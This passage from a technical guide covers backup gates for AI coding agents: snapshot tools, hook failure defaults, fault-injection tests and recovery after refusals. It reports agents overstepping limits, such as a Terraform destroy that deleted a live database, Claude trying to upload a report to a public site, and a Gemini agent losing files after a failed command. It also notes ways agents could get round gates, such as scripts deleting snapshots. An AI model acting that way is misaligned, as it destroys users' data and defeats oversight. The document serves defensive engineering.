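Newer systems take snapshots with less delay. *Planarian* (2026) describes one that takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox after every tool call, which preserves the state before the next call. On nine system-administration tasks, this made the whole task 1% slower, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 build and configuration tasks, the figures were under 3% and 59%. These percentages include the time the model spends thinking, so they aren't directly comparable with Yan's figure for a single command.

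It would be better to test whether the result meets the task's requirements than to rely on the exit status. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves properties that must always hold. Otherwise the system rolls back the transaction or compensates for its effects. The shop could require that the accountants' report still runs after the drop. That would catch the mistake immediately, but only if someone had remembered the report when writing the conditions.

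Some effects can also wait until the checks are done. *Cordon* (2026) records an agent's reversible local changes as they happen, holds back external effects, and then validates everything together. If a task changes files and sends an email, the email stays in a queue until the changes pass. Both approaches still need the backup, because someone may later regret a change that passed validation.

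### Parallax and its snapshots

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) avoids Yan's main mistake by keeping snapshots after an action succeeds. The agent can only propose actions. A separate program, the engine, validates them, saves the affected files and carries the actions out. Users can tell the snapshot component, Chronicle, to restore a file's earlier contents. Fokou compares it with database transaction logs. OpenParallax is the open-source implementation.

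If a validator crashes, times out or can't read its input, the engine blocks the action. It also denies the action if a question goes to a person and nobody replies within 300 seconds. Denial is the right default for an agent working at night, when a missing reply probably means the person is asleep. According to OpenParallax, an operator can disable failing closed in the settings.

One of the validators, a trained classifier that looks for malicious instructions, is an exception. Users have to download it separately, and if it is missing when the engine starts, the engine logs a single warning and relies on its fixed rules for that stage. So a missing classifier doesn't block any actions, although one that crashes while checking an action does block it. That may be acceptable when several other checks remain, but a backup gate shouldn't work this way, because a missing backup tool leaves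 the shop with no backup.

Fokou's paper doesn't apply the same explicit rules to snapshots. It describes Chronicle saving a file before a destructive action, but not what the engine does if the save fails. OpenParallax's *Engine Internals* lists the steps in order: validate the action, recompute its hash, take the snapshot, check where sensitive data is going, and execute. It doesn't include a branch for a failed snapshot either.

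OpenParallax's *Chronicle* fails open when it can't copy a file, for example because it lacks permission. It "silently" skips the file and records only those it did copy. On Linux and macOS, copying a file requires permission to read it, but deleting it depends on the permissions of the folder that contains it. The engine could therefore delete a file that Chronicle failed to copy, and the file would be lost.

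According to OpenParallax's *State Protection & Forensics*, snapshots "always run before mutations". The snapshot function may always run, but it doesn't protect a file it fails to save. Before executing an action, the engine should compare the list of files the action will change with the list of files Chronicle saved, and deny the action if any are missing from Chronicle's list.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than failed copies. Chronicle takes a snapshot only when the agent writes, deletes or moves a file with its own file tools. Shell commands get no snapshot, so `rm report.txt` deletes the report without saving a copy. Claude Code's undo feature has the same limitation. For a move, Chronicle saves the file being moved but not any file it replaces at the destination.

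Chronicle can also delete a good backup because it limits the number of snapshots. After each new snapshot, it deletes the oldest ones beyond the limit, which is 100 by default in Fokou's paper. Suppose an agent deletes a contract by mistake and then makes small edits to a report, each of which creates a snapshot. At one edit every 20 seconds, the copy of the contract would be gone after 100 edits, or about 33 minutes. The documentation gives the default as 100 in one place and 50 in another. With a limit of 50, the copy would last less than 17 minutes.

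The separate 30-day limit doesn't help, because Chronicle deletes a snapshot that exceeds either limit. In a long run, the agent will nearly always reach the limit on the number of snapshots first. An agent that keeps rewriting a status file can push out every useful snapshot without accessing the snapshot folder. An attacker who controls the agent could do the same on purpose.

A gate should therefore keep each backup for a minimum time, based on how long people take to notice a mistake. If the storage fills up before then, the gate should deny further destructive actions and alert someone instead of deleting a backup early. Grouping small edits into one backup would also help, since the shop is more likely to want this morning's version of the report than 100 versions from the last half-hour.

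### Who can delete what

None of this works if the agent can bypass the gate. If the shop gives the agent a database password that allows dropping tables, the agent can connect directly and drop them. The agent doesn't have to be malicious to do this, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

The gate must therefore hold the credentials for destructive actions, and the agent must have no way to read them. Fokou applies this strictly by running the agent in a process without access to files or tools. In PostgreSQL, the shop can give ownership of the orders table to an account that only the gate uses. An agent using an ordinary account with read permission then can't drop the table, however it phrases the command.

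The agent also has to be unable to alter the backups. Otherwise it might delete one to free disk space, or overwrite it with a newer and worse copy, after the gate had verified it. The shop can divide the permissions like this:

| Account | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read tables, ask the gate for changes | Change tables, reach the backup store |
| Backup writer | Read tables, add new backups | Change tables, overwrite or delete backups |
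| Executor | Change or drop tables after approval | Reach the backup store |
| Clean-up job | Delete backups that are past their keep-until date | Reach the database |

No account in the table can destroy both the orders and their backup. The verification step can use an account that can only read backups, and an administrator can hold a separate account for restoring them. The storage service should enforce the keep-until date itself, so a bug in the clean-up job can't delete a backup early.

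OpenParallax shows why the separation has to cover the programs an agent starts as well as the agent itself. It stores its snapshots in a folder inside the agent's workspace and blocks the agent from reading or writing there. But the engine that runs the agent's shell commands has full access to the machine. Fokou acknowledges that the validators check the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so a script that passes could apparently delete the snapshots along with the original files. A backup store on another machine, with credentials that neither the agent nor its scripts can read, would survive this.

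The barrier around the agent may also be missing. In Fokou's paper, the agent tests its sandbox at startup by trying forbidden operations, such as reading a file on the host machine, and the system refuses to start if any succeed. But according to OpenParallax's design notes, the agent starts normally on a computer that doesn't support the sandbox, such as one with an old operating system kernel, because the other protections still run. If a gate depends on keeping the agent away from credentials, an unavailable sandbox should instead leave the agent with read-only access.

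Holding the credentials makes the gate a more valuable target. Fokou accepts that the whole design fails if someone compromises the engine. The shop can limit the damage by running the executor and the backup writer as separate processes, each with only its own password. An attacker who took over the executor could still drop every table, but an administrator could restore them from backups the executor couldn't reach.

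## Testing what a tool does when its backup fails

The shop wrote its own gate, but other people wrote the database service, the backup tool and the coding agent that the gate depends on. Some of these products stop when a backup fails, and others carry on. The documentation covers part of this behavior, but an administrator has to find out the rest by making a backup fail on purpose and checking whether the data survive.

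### Databases, clusters and file systems

Amazon RDS runs databases on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. CloudFormation creates and deletes groups of AWS resources from a template. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines, and Velero backs up what Kubernetes runs. The table gives the long-standing behaviour of these products, PostgreSQL and one Linux package manager. Defaults can change, so the last column lists what to check in the version being used.

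| Product | What it saves or checks | If that fails | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion | Takes a final snapshot unless the request skips it | RDS can't snapshot a database in a "failed" state, and deletes one only if the request skips the snapshot | Whether the automated backups outlive the database |
| CloudFormation's `Snapshot` deletion policy | Takes a snapshot before deleting a database or disk | The deletion should stop with an error | A failed snapshot, and an update that replaces the database, which needs a separate policy |
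| PostgreSQL log archiving | Copies the log of changes to another place | PostgreSQL keeps the log files, retries and goes on running commands until its disk fills | Whether the gate notices the failure before a drop |
| Velero backup hook | Runs a command before a backup, for example to pause writes | The hook counts as an error by default, but a setting lets the backup continue | Whether the gate reads the backup's final status |
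| Kubernetes admission webhook | Asks an outside program whether to accept a change | `failurePolicy: Fail`, the default, rejects the change, and `Ignore` accepts it | Deleting a disposable object while the program is off |
| Snapshot before a package upgrade on Arch Linux | Takes a file-system snapshot | The upgrade stops only if the snapshot hook sets `AbortOnFail` | An upgrade after the snapshot command fails |

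PostgreSQL's choice makes sense for a shop that has to keep taking orders. But PostgreSQL also runs a drop while archiving is broken, and the log that could undo it may exist only on the database server's own disk. The gate therefore has to check the archive. PostgreSQL counts archiving failures in the `pg_stat_archiver` view, so the check is a short query.

Kubernetes denies the request by default if the outside program doesn't answer, and it waits at most 30 seconds. A 40 GB dump takes longer than that, so the program should look for a recent verified backup instead of making one.

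The exception in RDS is awkward because it affects databases that already have problems. Someone who tries to delete a failed database gets an error, but the deletion works once they add the option that skips the snapshot. An agent would probably find that option too, so the gate should treat it as a request to run without a backup and deny it.

Snapshots before upgrades are common on Linux. *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (Akita, 2026) describes snapper, which can take one before and after every installation. These snapshots are quick and use little space, but they share a disk with the original files, so Akita also copies files to another machine every night.

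### Which hook failures block a call

Many coding agents let users add a gate as a hook, a program that the harness runs before a tool call. The hook reads the proposed call and signals its decision mainly through its exit status. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a status of 2 blocks the call and a status of 0 leaves it to the usual permission rules. The call normally goes ahead after any other status, including 1, the usual failure code in Unix programs. It also goes ahead if the hook's script is missing or the hook runs past its time limit, ten minutes by default.

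From version 2.1.295, users can change this by adding the setting `onFailure: "block"` to a hook, which then denies the call if the hook can't start, times out, prints malformed output or returns an exit code other than 0 or 2. To test the setting, Anthropic suggests pointing the hook at a missing script and asking Claude to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. Claude Code should block `ls` if the setting is on and run it otherwise.

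The setting can't catch every failure:

- A hook that catches its own error, prints nothing and returns 0 looks exactly like a hook with no objection. The Python script that logged a failed backup and dropped the table anyway would have the same effect here.
- A hook that never matches the call never fails. For example, the filter `mcp__memory` matches none of the tools on a server called "memory", because it lacks the `.*` that covers their names.
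- A hook that runs in the background can't block anything, with or without the setting.
- Matching hooks run in parallel, so if one hook makes the backup and another checks it, the check may start before the backup exists. One script should do both in order.

The same hook can also behave differently on different computers. On Windows computers without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, some hooks block the call when they fail. Once Git Bash is installed, these hooks let the call through when they fail, unless `onFailure` is set. An administrator should therefore repeat the test after changing the computer's software, as well as after changing the gate.

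Other coding agents have similar rules:

| Agent | What blocks a call | After another error status | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Status 2, or a "deny" in the hook's output | The call runs, unless `onFailure` is "block" | The same |
| Gemini CLI | Status 2, or a "deny" in the hook's output | The user gets a warning and the call runs | Unspecified, so test it |
| Codex | Status 2 | The call runs | Test it |

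The Gemini CLI row comes from Google's *Hooks reference*, which gives a default time limit of 60 seconds but doesn't specify whether the call runs after a timeout. The Codex row comes from Vaughan (2026), a March guide that isn't OpenAI documentation. According to Vaughan, the most common mistake in writing these hooks is using status 1 instead of 2.

Gemini CLI now has fewer users. Google's *An important update* (2026) announced that the tool would stop serving consumer accounts on 18 June and named Antigravity CLI as the replacement. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that business licences and paid API keys would keep working. A team that moved its hooks to Antigravity CLI should test them again.

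Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, has an option like `onFailure` called `strict`, which turns hook failures into denials and is off by default. These defaults suit hooks that tidy up code or send notifications, because a typo in one of them shouldn't stop work. They are wrong for a backup gate, and the person who installs the gate has to change them.

### What the undo features save

Coding agents also keep copies of files so that users can undo changes. Whether such a copy can serve as the backup depends mostly on whether it covers changes made by shell commands.

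| Tool | What it saves | Does it cover shell commands? | If saving fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code checkpoints | Files that Claude changes with its own editing tools | No | Unspecified |
| Gemini CLI checkpoints | All project files, when the user approves a tool that changes files | Test it | Test it |
| Cline checkpoints | Project files, each time the agent edits a file or runs a command | Yes, within the project | Test it |
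| doover 0.1.0 | Files that a shell command is about to change | Yes, with limits | The command runs |

Anthropic lists other gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints. Restoring a checkpoint skips any file that is a symbolic or hard link and warns the user. It usually doesn't undo edits by a subagent, a second agent that Claude starts for part of a task. Google's *Checkpointing* gives two file-editing tools as examples of what triggers a copy in Gemini CLI. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes wider coverage, but a copy of the project's files can't restore a table on a database server.

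doover is a small open-source program that fills the gap for shell commands. It runs as a Claude Code hook and works out which files a command will affect, including files outside the project. It copies those files and then lets the command run. If it can't tell what a command does, as with an unfamiliar script, it copies the working folder and records that the coverage was a best effort. For `DROP TABLE` it can only record that the change is unrecoverable.

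To keep a large folder from holding up the agent, doover also stops copying after five seconds. Its developers measured about 0.19 milliseconds per file on an Apple computer, so it can copy roughly 26,000 files in that time. Copying a folder with 48,218 files, the number lost in September, would take about nine seconds, so doover would save only part of it and then let the deletion run. It would record that the copy was partial, and by default it refuses to replace a full folder with a partial copy.

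doover is open about failing open. If it breaks, it exits cleanly and the command runs. A clean exit is also what Claude Code treats as "no objection", so `onFailure` probably wouldn't help. The shop could instead write one script that runs doover, reads its record of the command and returns 2 unless the copy is complete. That would turn a useful safety net into a gate, although only for local files. By default doover also keeps its history for at most seven days, on the same disk as the originals.

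### Breaking the backup on purpose

The shop needs a disposable test server for this, with the same software versions, gate and account permissions as the real one. A test goes like this:

1. Record the orders table's internal number, row count and checksum, using an account that the gate doesn't use.
2. Send the drop directly to the harness as a tool call. If a model has to ask for the drop, it may decide not to, and the run then reveals nothing about the gate.
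3. Leave the backup working on the first run and check that the gate allows the drop. Otherwise a gate that denies everything would pass every test.
4. Rebuild the table, record it again, cause one fault and send the same call.
5. Record the table once more, and collect evidence that the fault really happened.

The test passes only if the table is unchanged. A "denied" message isn't enough, because the harness could return it after the drop has run. Checking the table's internal number shows whether the system dropped the table and then restored it. If the table is unchanged but the fault never happened, the run doesn't count and the administrator has to repeat it.

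| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | Give the backup store a disk half the size of the dump | Denial with the dump's error | The partial file and the "no space" message |
| Revoked write permission | Take away the backup writer's right to add files | Denial before any data moves | The permission error and the absence of a new file |
| Network cut during upload | Block traffic to the store when half the dump has arrived | Denial, at the time limit if not sooner | The incomplete upload and the time of the denial |
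| Truncated file | Cut a finished dump in half just before the check | Denial because rows are missing | The dump program's exit status of 0 and the two row counts |
| Killed gate process | Kill the gate during the dump, during the check and just after approval | No drop, and a restarted gate rejects the old approval | The database's own log, which should contain no drop |
| Timeout | Replace the check with a program that never answers | Denial at the time limit and a message to a person | The time of the denial and the message |
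| Backup of the wrong target | Dump a table on another server with the same name and row count but different orders | Denial because the servers differ | Both addresses in the gate's log |
| Expired backup | Change one order after the dump, and in another run wait until the approval expires | Denial in both runs | The times of the dump, the change and the attempted drop |

Some of these faults are easy to set up incorrectly. The Unix administrator account can ignore ordinary file permissions, so revoking a permission has no effect if the backup program runs under that account. A firewall can cut the network either by rejecting traffic, which gives an immediate error, or by discarding it, which makes the upload hang. A hang is more likely to expose a missing time limit, so the shop should test both.

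A separate test should kill the gate after it sends the drop command, because by then a verified backup exists and the table may already be gone. The restarted gate passes if it logs the outcome as unknown, keeps the backup and doesn't send the command again.

After these tests, the administrator should do a few runs in which the real agent chooses its own tool calls, to see whether its commands reach the gate. Claude Code, for example, can also start shell commands through its Monitor tool, and Anthropic's documentation indicates that hooks set up for the Bash tool cover those commands only from version 2.1.314. On an earlier version, a gate that relies on a Bash hook could pass every test above and still miss a deletion run through Monitor.

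### How many trials are enough

Suppose the gate wrongly lets the drop run in a fraction *p* of the cases in which the backup has failed. The chance of seeing no wrong drop in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The last column gives the expected loss if the gate's failure rate is the highest consistent with the trials. It uses the earlier example of 10 mistakes without a backup, at $140,000 each.

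| Trials with no wrong drop | Failure rate is below | Expected loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | $195,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $69,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $14,000 |

So Yan's 20 attempts per category, even with perfect results, would leave the shop exposed to a large loss. If one of 59 trials ends in a wrong drop, the shop needs 93 trials in total, with no more failures, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%. Normally, it should instead repair the fault and restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different gate.

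The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the failures that will happen in use. Running the same full-disk test 299 times satisfies neither condition. The gate is ordinary software, so it will probably do the same thing each time. The trials should vary in ways that could matter, such as the size of the table, how much of the dump has been written when the disk fills, and when the gate stops running.

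Pooling trials of different faults can also mislead. If the shop runs 20 trials of each of the eight faults and every one passes, the 160 trials suggest a failure rate below 1.9%. But that applies only if the eight faults are equally common in real use. If most real failures are network cuts, the relevant figure is still the 14% for 20 trials of that fault. Running 59 trials of each fault takes 472 runs, which would finish overnight at a minute each on a small test database.

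### Figures to track in use

Tests can't cover every fault, so the shop should keep measuring once the gate is running.

The target for destructive actions run without a verified backup is zero. The count has to come from the database's log, because the gate has no record of commands that bypassed it. If the database logged 503 drops in a month and the gate approved 500, three drops bypassed the gate, and someone has to find out how.

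**Correct actions refused.** The owner of the data has to review the refusals, or a sample of them, to determine which actions were correct. Suppose the gate refuses 12 actions in a month and the owner would have wanted 11 of them. The gate can still be worth having, as in the earlier example. Comparing those 11 with all the correct actions that agents proposed is more useful than comparing them with the 12 refusals. If agents proposed 511 correct actions, the gate delayed about 2% of them, which cost $1,650 at $150 per refusal.

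**Restore success** is the share of planned restores that finished and matched the original. A restore that never started counts as a failure, because leaving it out would hide a broken schedule.

Restore time runs from the decision to restore until people can use the data again. The slowest recent restore is a better guide than the average. The owner should compare it with how long the business can wait.

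Someone also has to see these figures. GitLab's backups failed unnoticed because the warning emails never arrived. A stale display is easier to notice than a missing email. Akita keeps a small display on the desktop that shows the age of the last backup (19 hours in the published screenshot) and changes colour if a job is late or fails.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free data engineering courses, lost a database with two and a half years of students' work. He had thought he had daily backups.

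Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created in a state file. If that file is missing, Terraform assumes that nothing exists yet. According to Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, this is what happened on the night of 26 February:

1. He asked Claude Code to set up a new website from a new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to create duplicates of everything. He stopped it partway.
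2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the laptop in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file, which he didn't notice.
4. The agent had trouble deleting some resources one by one and proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. He let it run, because he thought the file listed only duplicates.
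5. The command deleted the live database, the network and the servers. The database's automated snapshots went too.

Fortune (2026) blamed the incident on a small set-up mistake made on the new laptop. That mistake started the trouble, but swapping the state file in step 3 pointed `terraform destroy` at the live database. The same command would have been harmless a little earlier. This is the same problem as with `make clean`, and it is the "wrong target" fault from the test table. The command doesn't name the resources it will destroy, so a gate would have had to check the list of them. Terraform has a partial remedy, because it can save a plan to a file and will not apply that plan if the state has changed since.

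In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he wasn't worried at first because he knew AWS made a backup at two every morning. That night's backup appeared in the event log, but he couldn't open it. He hadn't known that deleting the database would also delete its backups.

AWS keeps manual snapshots when it deletes a database, and it would normally have taken a final snapshot too. But AWS support told Grigorev that the request was to delete everything, so Terraform's request presumably included skipping the final snapshot. The test in the first table, deleting a disposable database in the same way and looking for its backups, would have revealed the missing snapshot for the price of running a small database for an hour.

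AWS staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. As with Railway's offsite copy of the PocketOS data, nobody could have verified this backup in advance. Grigorev had to upgrade his support plan to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

### A restore every night

Grigorev added several safeguards while he waited. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared storage and began keeping backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also automated a restore test:

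1. At about 2 a.m., AWS makes its usual backup.
2. At about 3 a.m., a script creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. Another script counts the rows in one table to confirm that the database works.
4. If the check passes, the script stops the new database, so he pays for storage but not for computing.
5. The script then deletes the previous day's restored copy.

This measures restore success and restore time every day, and leaves a copy that he can start quickly in an emergency. It also deletes the old copy only after the new one has passed, which is itself a backup precondition. A fault test should confirm that if the restore fails one night, yesterday's copy is still there in the morning.

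The check could be stricter. Counting rows succeeds even if the count is zero, so the Railway customer's empty backups would have passed. Comparing the count with the live table's, and including the large table of students' answers, would catch that with almost no extra work.

If the nights are independent, a month of successful nights puts the failure rate below about 10%, and a year puts it below 1%. They are not fully independent, because the same scripts run every night and a mistake in the check would recur. Occasionally restoring a backup by hand, then opening the site and looking for a particular student's homework, is a useful second check.

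Deletion protection needs its own test because it works differently from a backup gate. It blocks deletion whether or not a backup exists, and Grigorev acknowledges that anyone with enough access can switch it off. The administrator should use the agent's credentials to run `terraform destroy` on a disposable database and to try turning the protection off. Both attempts should fail. If the second succeeds, the protection will stop an accidental deletion but not an agent that responds to the error by turning the protection off.

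The same credentials shouldn't be able to delete the independent backups. Grigorev kept everything in one AWS account, which he considers a fair trade-off for a one-person project. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads the generated plan and runs the commands himself.

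## What to do after a refusal

A refusal keeps the orders table safe but leaves the developer's job unfinished. The fault that made the backup fail may clear in ten seconds, or an administrator may have to buy a bigger disk. The harness should therefore work through a fixed list of responses, starting with the ones that still produce a verified backup.

### Six responses in order

1. Retry the backup a few times, if the fault looks temporary.
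2. Repair whatever broke the backup.
3. Back up to another approved location.
4. Replace the action with a reversible one.
5. Ask a person.
6. Stop, and report the task as incomplete.

If one of the first three works, the gate can allow the original drop. The fourth gives up the drop for now but may still meet the developer's need. The last two take up someone's time.

Retrying the backup makes sense when the connection was lost or the server was busy. If each retry has a 50% chance of getting past a temporary fault, three retries will get past 87.5% of such faults, and a fourth would add only about six percentage points. Retrying doesn't help when the disk is full, and each attempt may leave another partial file behind.

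The harness should retry calls itself after temporary errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by the right response. The agent should repeat the same call after a temporary error, change the value named in the error after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. When a temporary error reached the model as an ordinary tool result, five of the six open models tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. An agent built on such a model could easily give up on a backup that would have worked on the second attempt.

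The harness can also identify which step failed, whereas software that has only the error text often can't classify the failure. On one benchmark, Woo and colleagues' rules for reading error messages attached the right advice to 29.8% of the errors, the wrong advice to 3.9% and none to the rest.

Retrying the dump is safe because it only reads the database. Retrying the drop is riskier because a call that returned an error may still have taken effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether the intended result already exists before sending a call again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only with proof that the first call didn't run, or with an idempotency key. An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid running it twice.

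Repairing the backup could mean renewing an expired password or installing the right version of pg_dump, which is all GitLab needed. The agent can often find the cause with read-only access. The gate has to check repairs too, because some are destructive. For example, deleting last month's dumps to make room for today's would fix the error but could remove the only good copy of something else.

The harness should choose the other backup location from a list the shop approved in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. A dump of the orders table contains customers' names and addresses, so saving it to a location the agent improvised could expose that data.

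### What the refusal message should contain

Suppose the harness returns only this:

```
Error: command failed with exit status 1
```

The agent can't tell from this whether the dump or the drop failed, whether the table still exists or whether another attempt would help. A useful message answers these questions and lists what the agent may do next:

```
DENIED: drop table "orders". The drop did not run.
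What failed: the dump stopped because the backup disk is full.
             Retrying will not help until someone frees space.
Unchanged:   "orders" still exists, with all 20 million rows.
Covers:      any action that would remove or overwrite these rows.
Allowed:     1. request a dump to the second backup store
             2. rename the table to "orders_retired"
             3. continue with work that does not need the drop
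Otherwise:   report the task as incomplete. The database
             administrator has been told (ticket 4127).
```

An agent whose command is refused may try another way to get the same effect, so the refusal has to cover the effect, not just that command. CAPER's refusals, for example, include a reason and an instruction not to retry the same operation in another form.

The fuller refusal messages that Sankar and colleagues tested reduced blocked calls and also helped agents recover. Across five models, the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly, by first meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Most denied actions stayed denied, as many of them should have. In one test case from *TraceDance* (2026), only four of nine models applied the fix given in the error message.

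Small changes in wording can greatly affect some models' decisions. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid idempotency key and an extra, unneeded key. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. A refusal message should therefore leave out options that the agent can't use, especially ones with helpful-sounding names.

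Where the message appears in the conversation can also matter. Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the conversation and added a note about it to the user's earlier request. Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after an unrecoverable error, and it stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when they added "Do not call any tool again". When they kept the failed call and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Other models gained little from the second arrangement and one did slightly worse, so a team should test its own model.

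Yan describes a similar problem, a "stubbornness loop", in which small models repeat a command that the sandbox has just refused. Yan observed this in an agent running on a tiny model with about 26 million parameters and does not report how often it occurred. Yan suggests explaining the sandbox in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent treats a refusal as a limit rather than a typing error.

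Larger models don't always respect a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that the available documents couldn't answer. When the search tool refused and explained why, three agents went from declining 24.4% of these questions to 83.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although an instruction in the prompt raised them to 17.3%. Answering a question after a failed search is much less serious than deleting a table, and these models may be more careful about deletion. But the result is a good reason to use the refusal message to help the agent and rely on the gate to block the action.

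The harness also needs to stop the agent after a set number of refusals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode stops the agent and brings in a person after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running where no person can answer, the program ends. The shop could use a similar limit, since an agent that has tried to remove the same table three times is unlikely to find a better approach on the fourth attempt.

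### Reversible substitutes

Renaming the orders table is one of several reversible substitutes, which take something out of use without destroying it.

| Instead of | Do this | To undo it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table | Rename it | Rename it back | Programs that use the old name fail |
| Deleting files | Move them to a quarantine folder | Move them back | A careless move can overwrite files |
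| Deleting records | Mark them as deleted, and remove them after a waiting period | Remove the mark | The final removal is permanent |
| Deleting a cloud disk | Detach it from its server | Attach it again | The shop keeps paying for it |
| Deleting a server | Stop it | Start it | Some servers lose temporary disks when they stop |

Renaming the table can also reveal who still uses it. If a program fails the next morning because it can't find "orders", the shop learns that the program still needs the table. But a PostgreSQL view follows its table through a rename, so the accountants' yearly report would keep working and nobody would learn that it needs the table. The developer should also list the views that depend on the table before treating a month without failures as proof that nobody needs it.

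Moving files can be less safe than it sounds. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts a case from July 2025 in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved each file, and the files were lost. This can happen because some systems treat a move to a nonexistent folder as a rename, so every file gets the same new name and overwrites the one before.

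A quarantine tool should confirm that the destination folder exists, refuse to overwrite anything, and record each file's old and new location so that the moves can be undone. When the user asked the Gemini agent to reverse its work, it couldn't, because its account of where the files were was wrong. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should depend on systems outside the agent.

Soft delete postpones the loss without preventing it. Suppose the shop marks the old orders as deleted and a scheduled job removes them after 30 days. The job is the destructive action, and it runs when nobody is thinking about the orders. The gate should check for a verified backup when the job runs, and the job should leave the rows alone if there isn't one. The waiting period also has to be long enough for someone to notice a mistake with that data. Thirty days is plenty if the mistake stops the website, but far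 too short if it affects a table that the accountants read once a year.

Detaching a disk or stopping a server can be destructive if the agent does it carelessly. A database may hold recent changes in memory, so the agent has to shut it down before detaching its disk. Some cloud servers have temporary disks that the provider erases when the server stops. Many companies also run scripts that delete unattached disks to save money, and these could delete the disk the agent meant to keep. The gate should classify each substitute as a separate action, and whoever approves it should label the disk with an owner and a date.

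### Holding outside effects until a check

An email has no equivalent of a rename, but the harness can delay it. *Cordon* (June 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task at once:

1. The agent's file changes go into a temporary copy, so the agent can see its own work but nobody else can.
2. Emails, network requests and other outside effects go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content came from, and whether anyone has approved it.
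3. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting effects together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules.
4. If the check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the effects. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the effects.

Suppose the agent has to drop the orders table and email customers that their old order history is no longer available. If the email goes out first and the backup then fails, customers receive a false announcement. If the harness instead holds the email in an outbox, it cancels the email when the gate denies the drop.

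Checking the task as a whole also catches problems that no single step reveals. In one of Cordon's examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and sends the summary to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the summary may contain the key.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks that, without protection, all led to a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file or deleting a large number of files. Cordon stopped the harm in all 45. The researchers' imitations of nine kinds of existing defence stopped it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. The researchers designed both the tasks and the imitations, and Cordon's rules check for these harms, so the result shows that Cordon works as designed but is much weaker evidence about harms that nobody anticipated.

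| How the tests handled risky effects | Average time per task | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Approve all of them | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Reject them | 23.6 seconds | 36 |
| Approve some | 31.1 seconds | 40 |

Approving everything made tasks 23% slower. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks were about a quarter faster than without Cordon, partly because Cordon ended some harmful runs early. Judging by these figures, approval took only about 12 or 13 seconds per task, but the wait could easily be eight hours if the approver is asleep.

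Cordon was also better than Git at undoing file changes. In 15 trials of a failed step, Cordon restored the files every time, and the rollback itself took a median of 4 milliseconds. An ordinary Git reset typically left 73 differences, because it ignores files that Git doesn't track. Adding a clean-up command worked in 12 of 15 trials, and failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

These results apply only to actions that pass through Cordon. An unsupported plugin can make changes that Cordon doesn't detect, and the temporary copy covers files, not databases on other servers. For the shop, the drop would have to wait in the outbox, as an email would, and would still need its own dump before release. To save time, the prototype also omits folders such as `.git`, which holds a project's history, from its snapshots, so anyone using it should test what happens to that folder.

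Delay also hinders some tasks. An agent that has to ask a supplier a question can't continue while the question sits in the outbox.

### When the deletion was meant to free the space

The six responses can become circular. Suppose the shop keeps its database and its dumps on the same 50 GB disk, which has 0.2 GB free. The developer tells the agent to drop the 6 GB orders table to make room, but the gate requires a dump first. Even if the dump compresses thirteenfold, it needs almost 0.5 GB, so it fails, and the gate denies the drop that would have made room for it.

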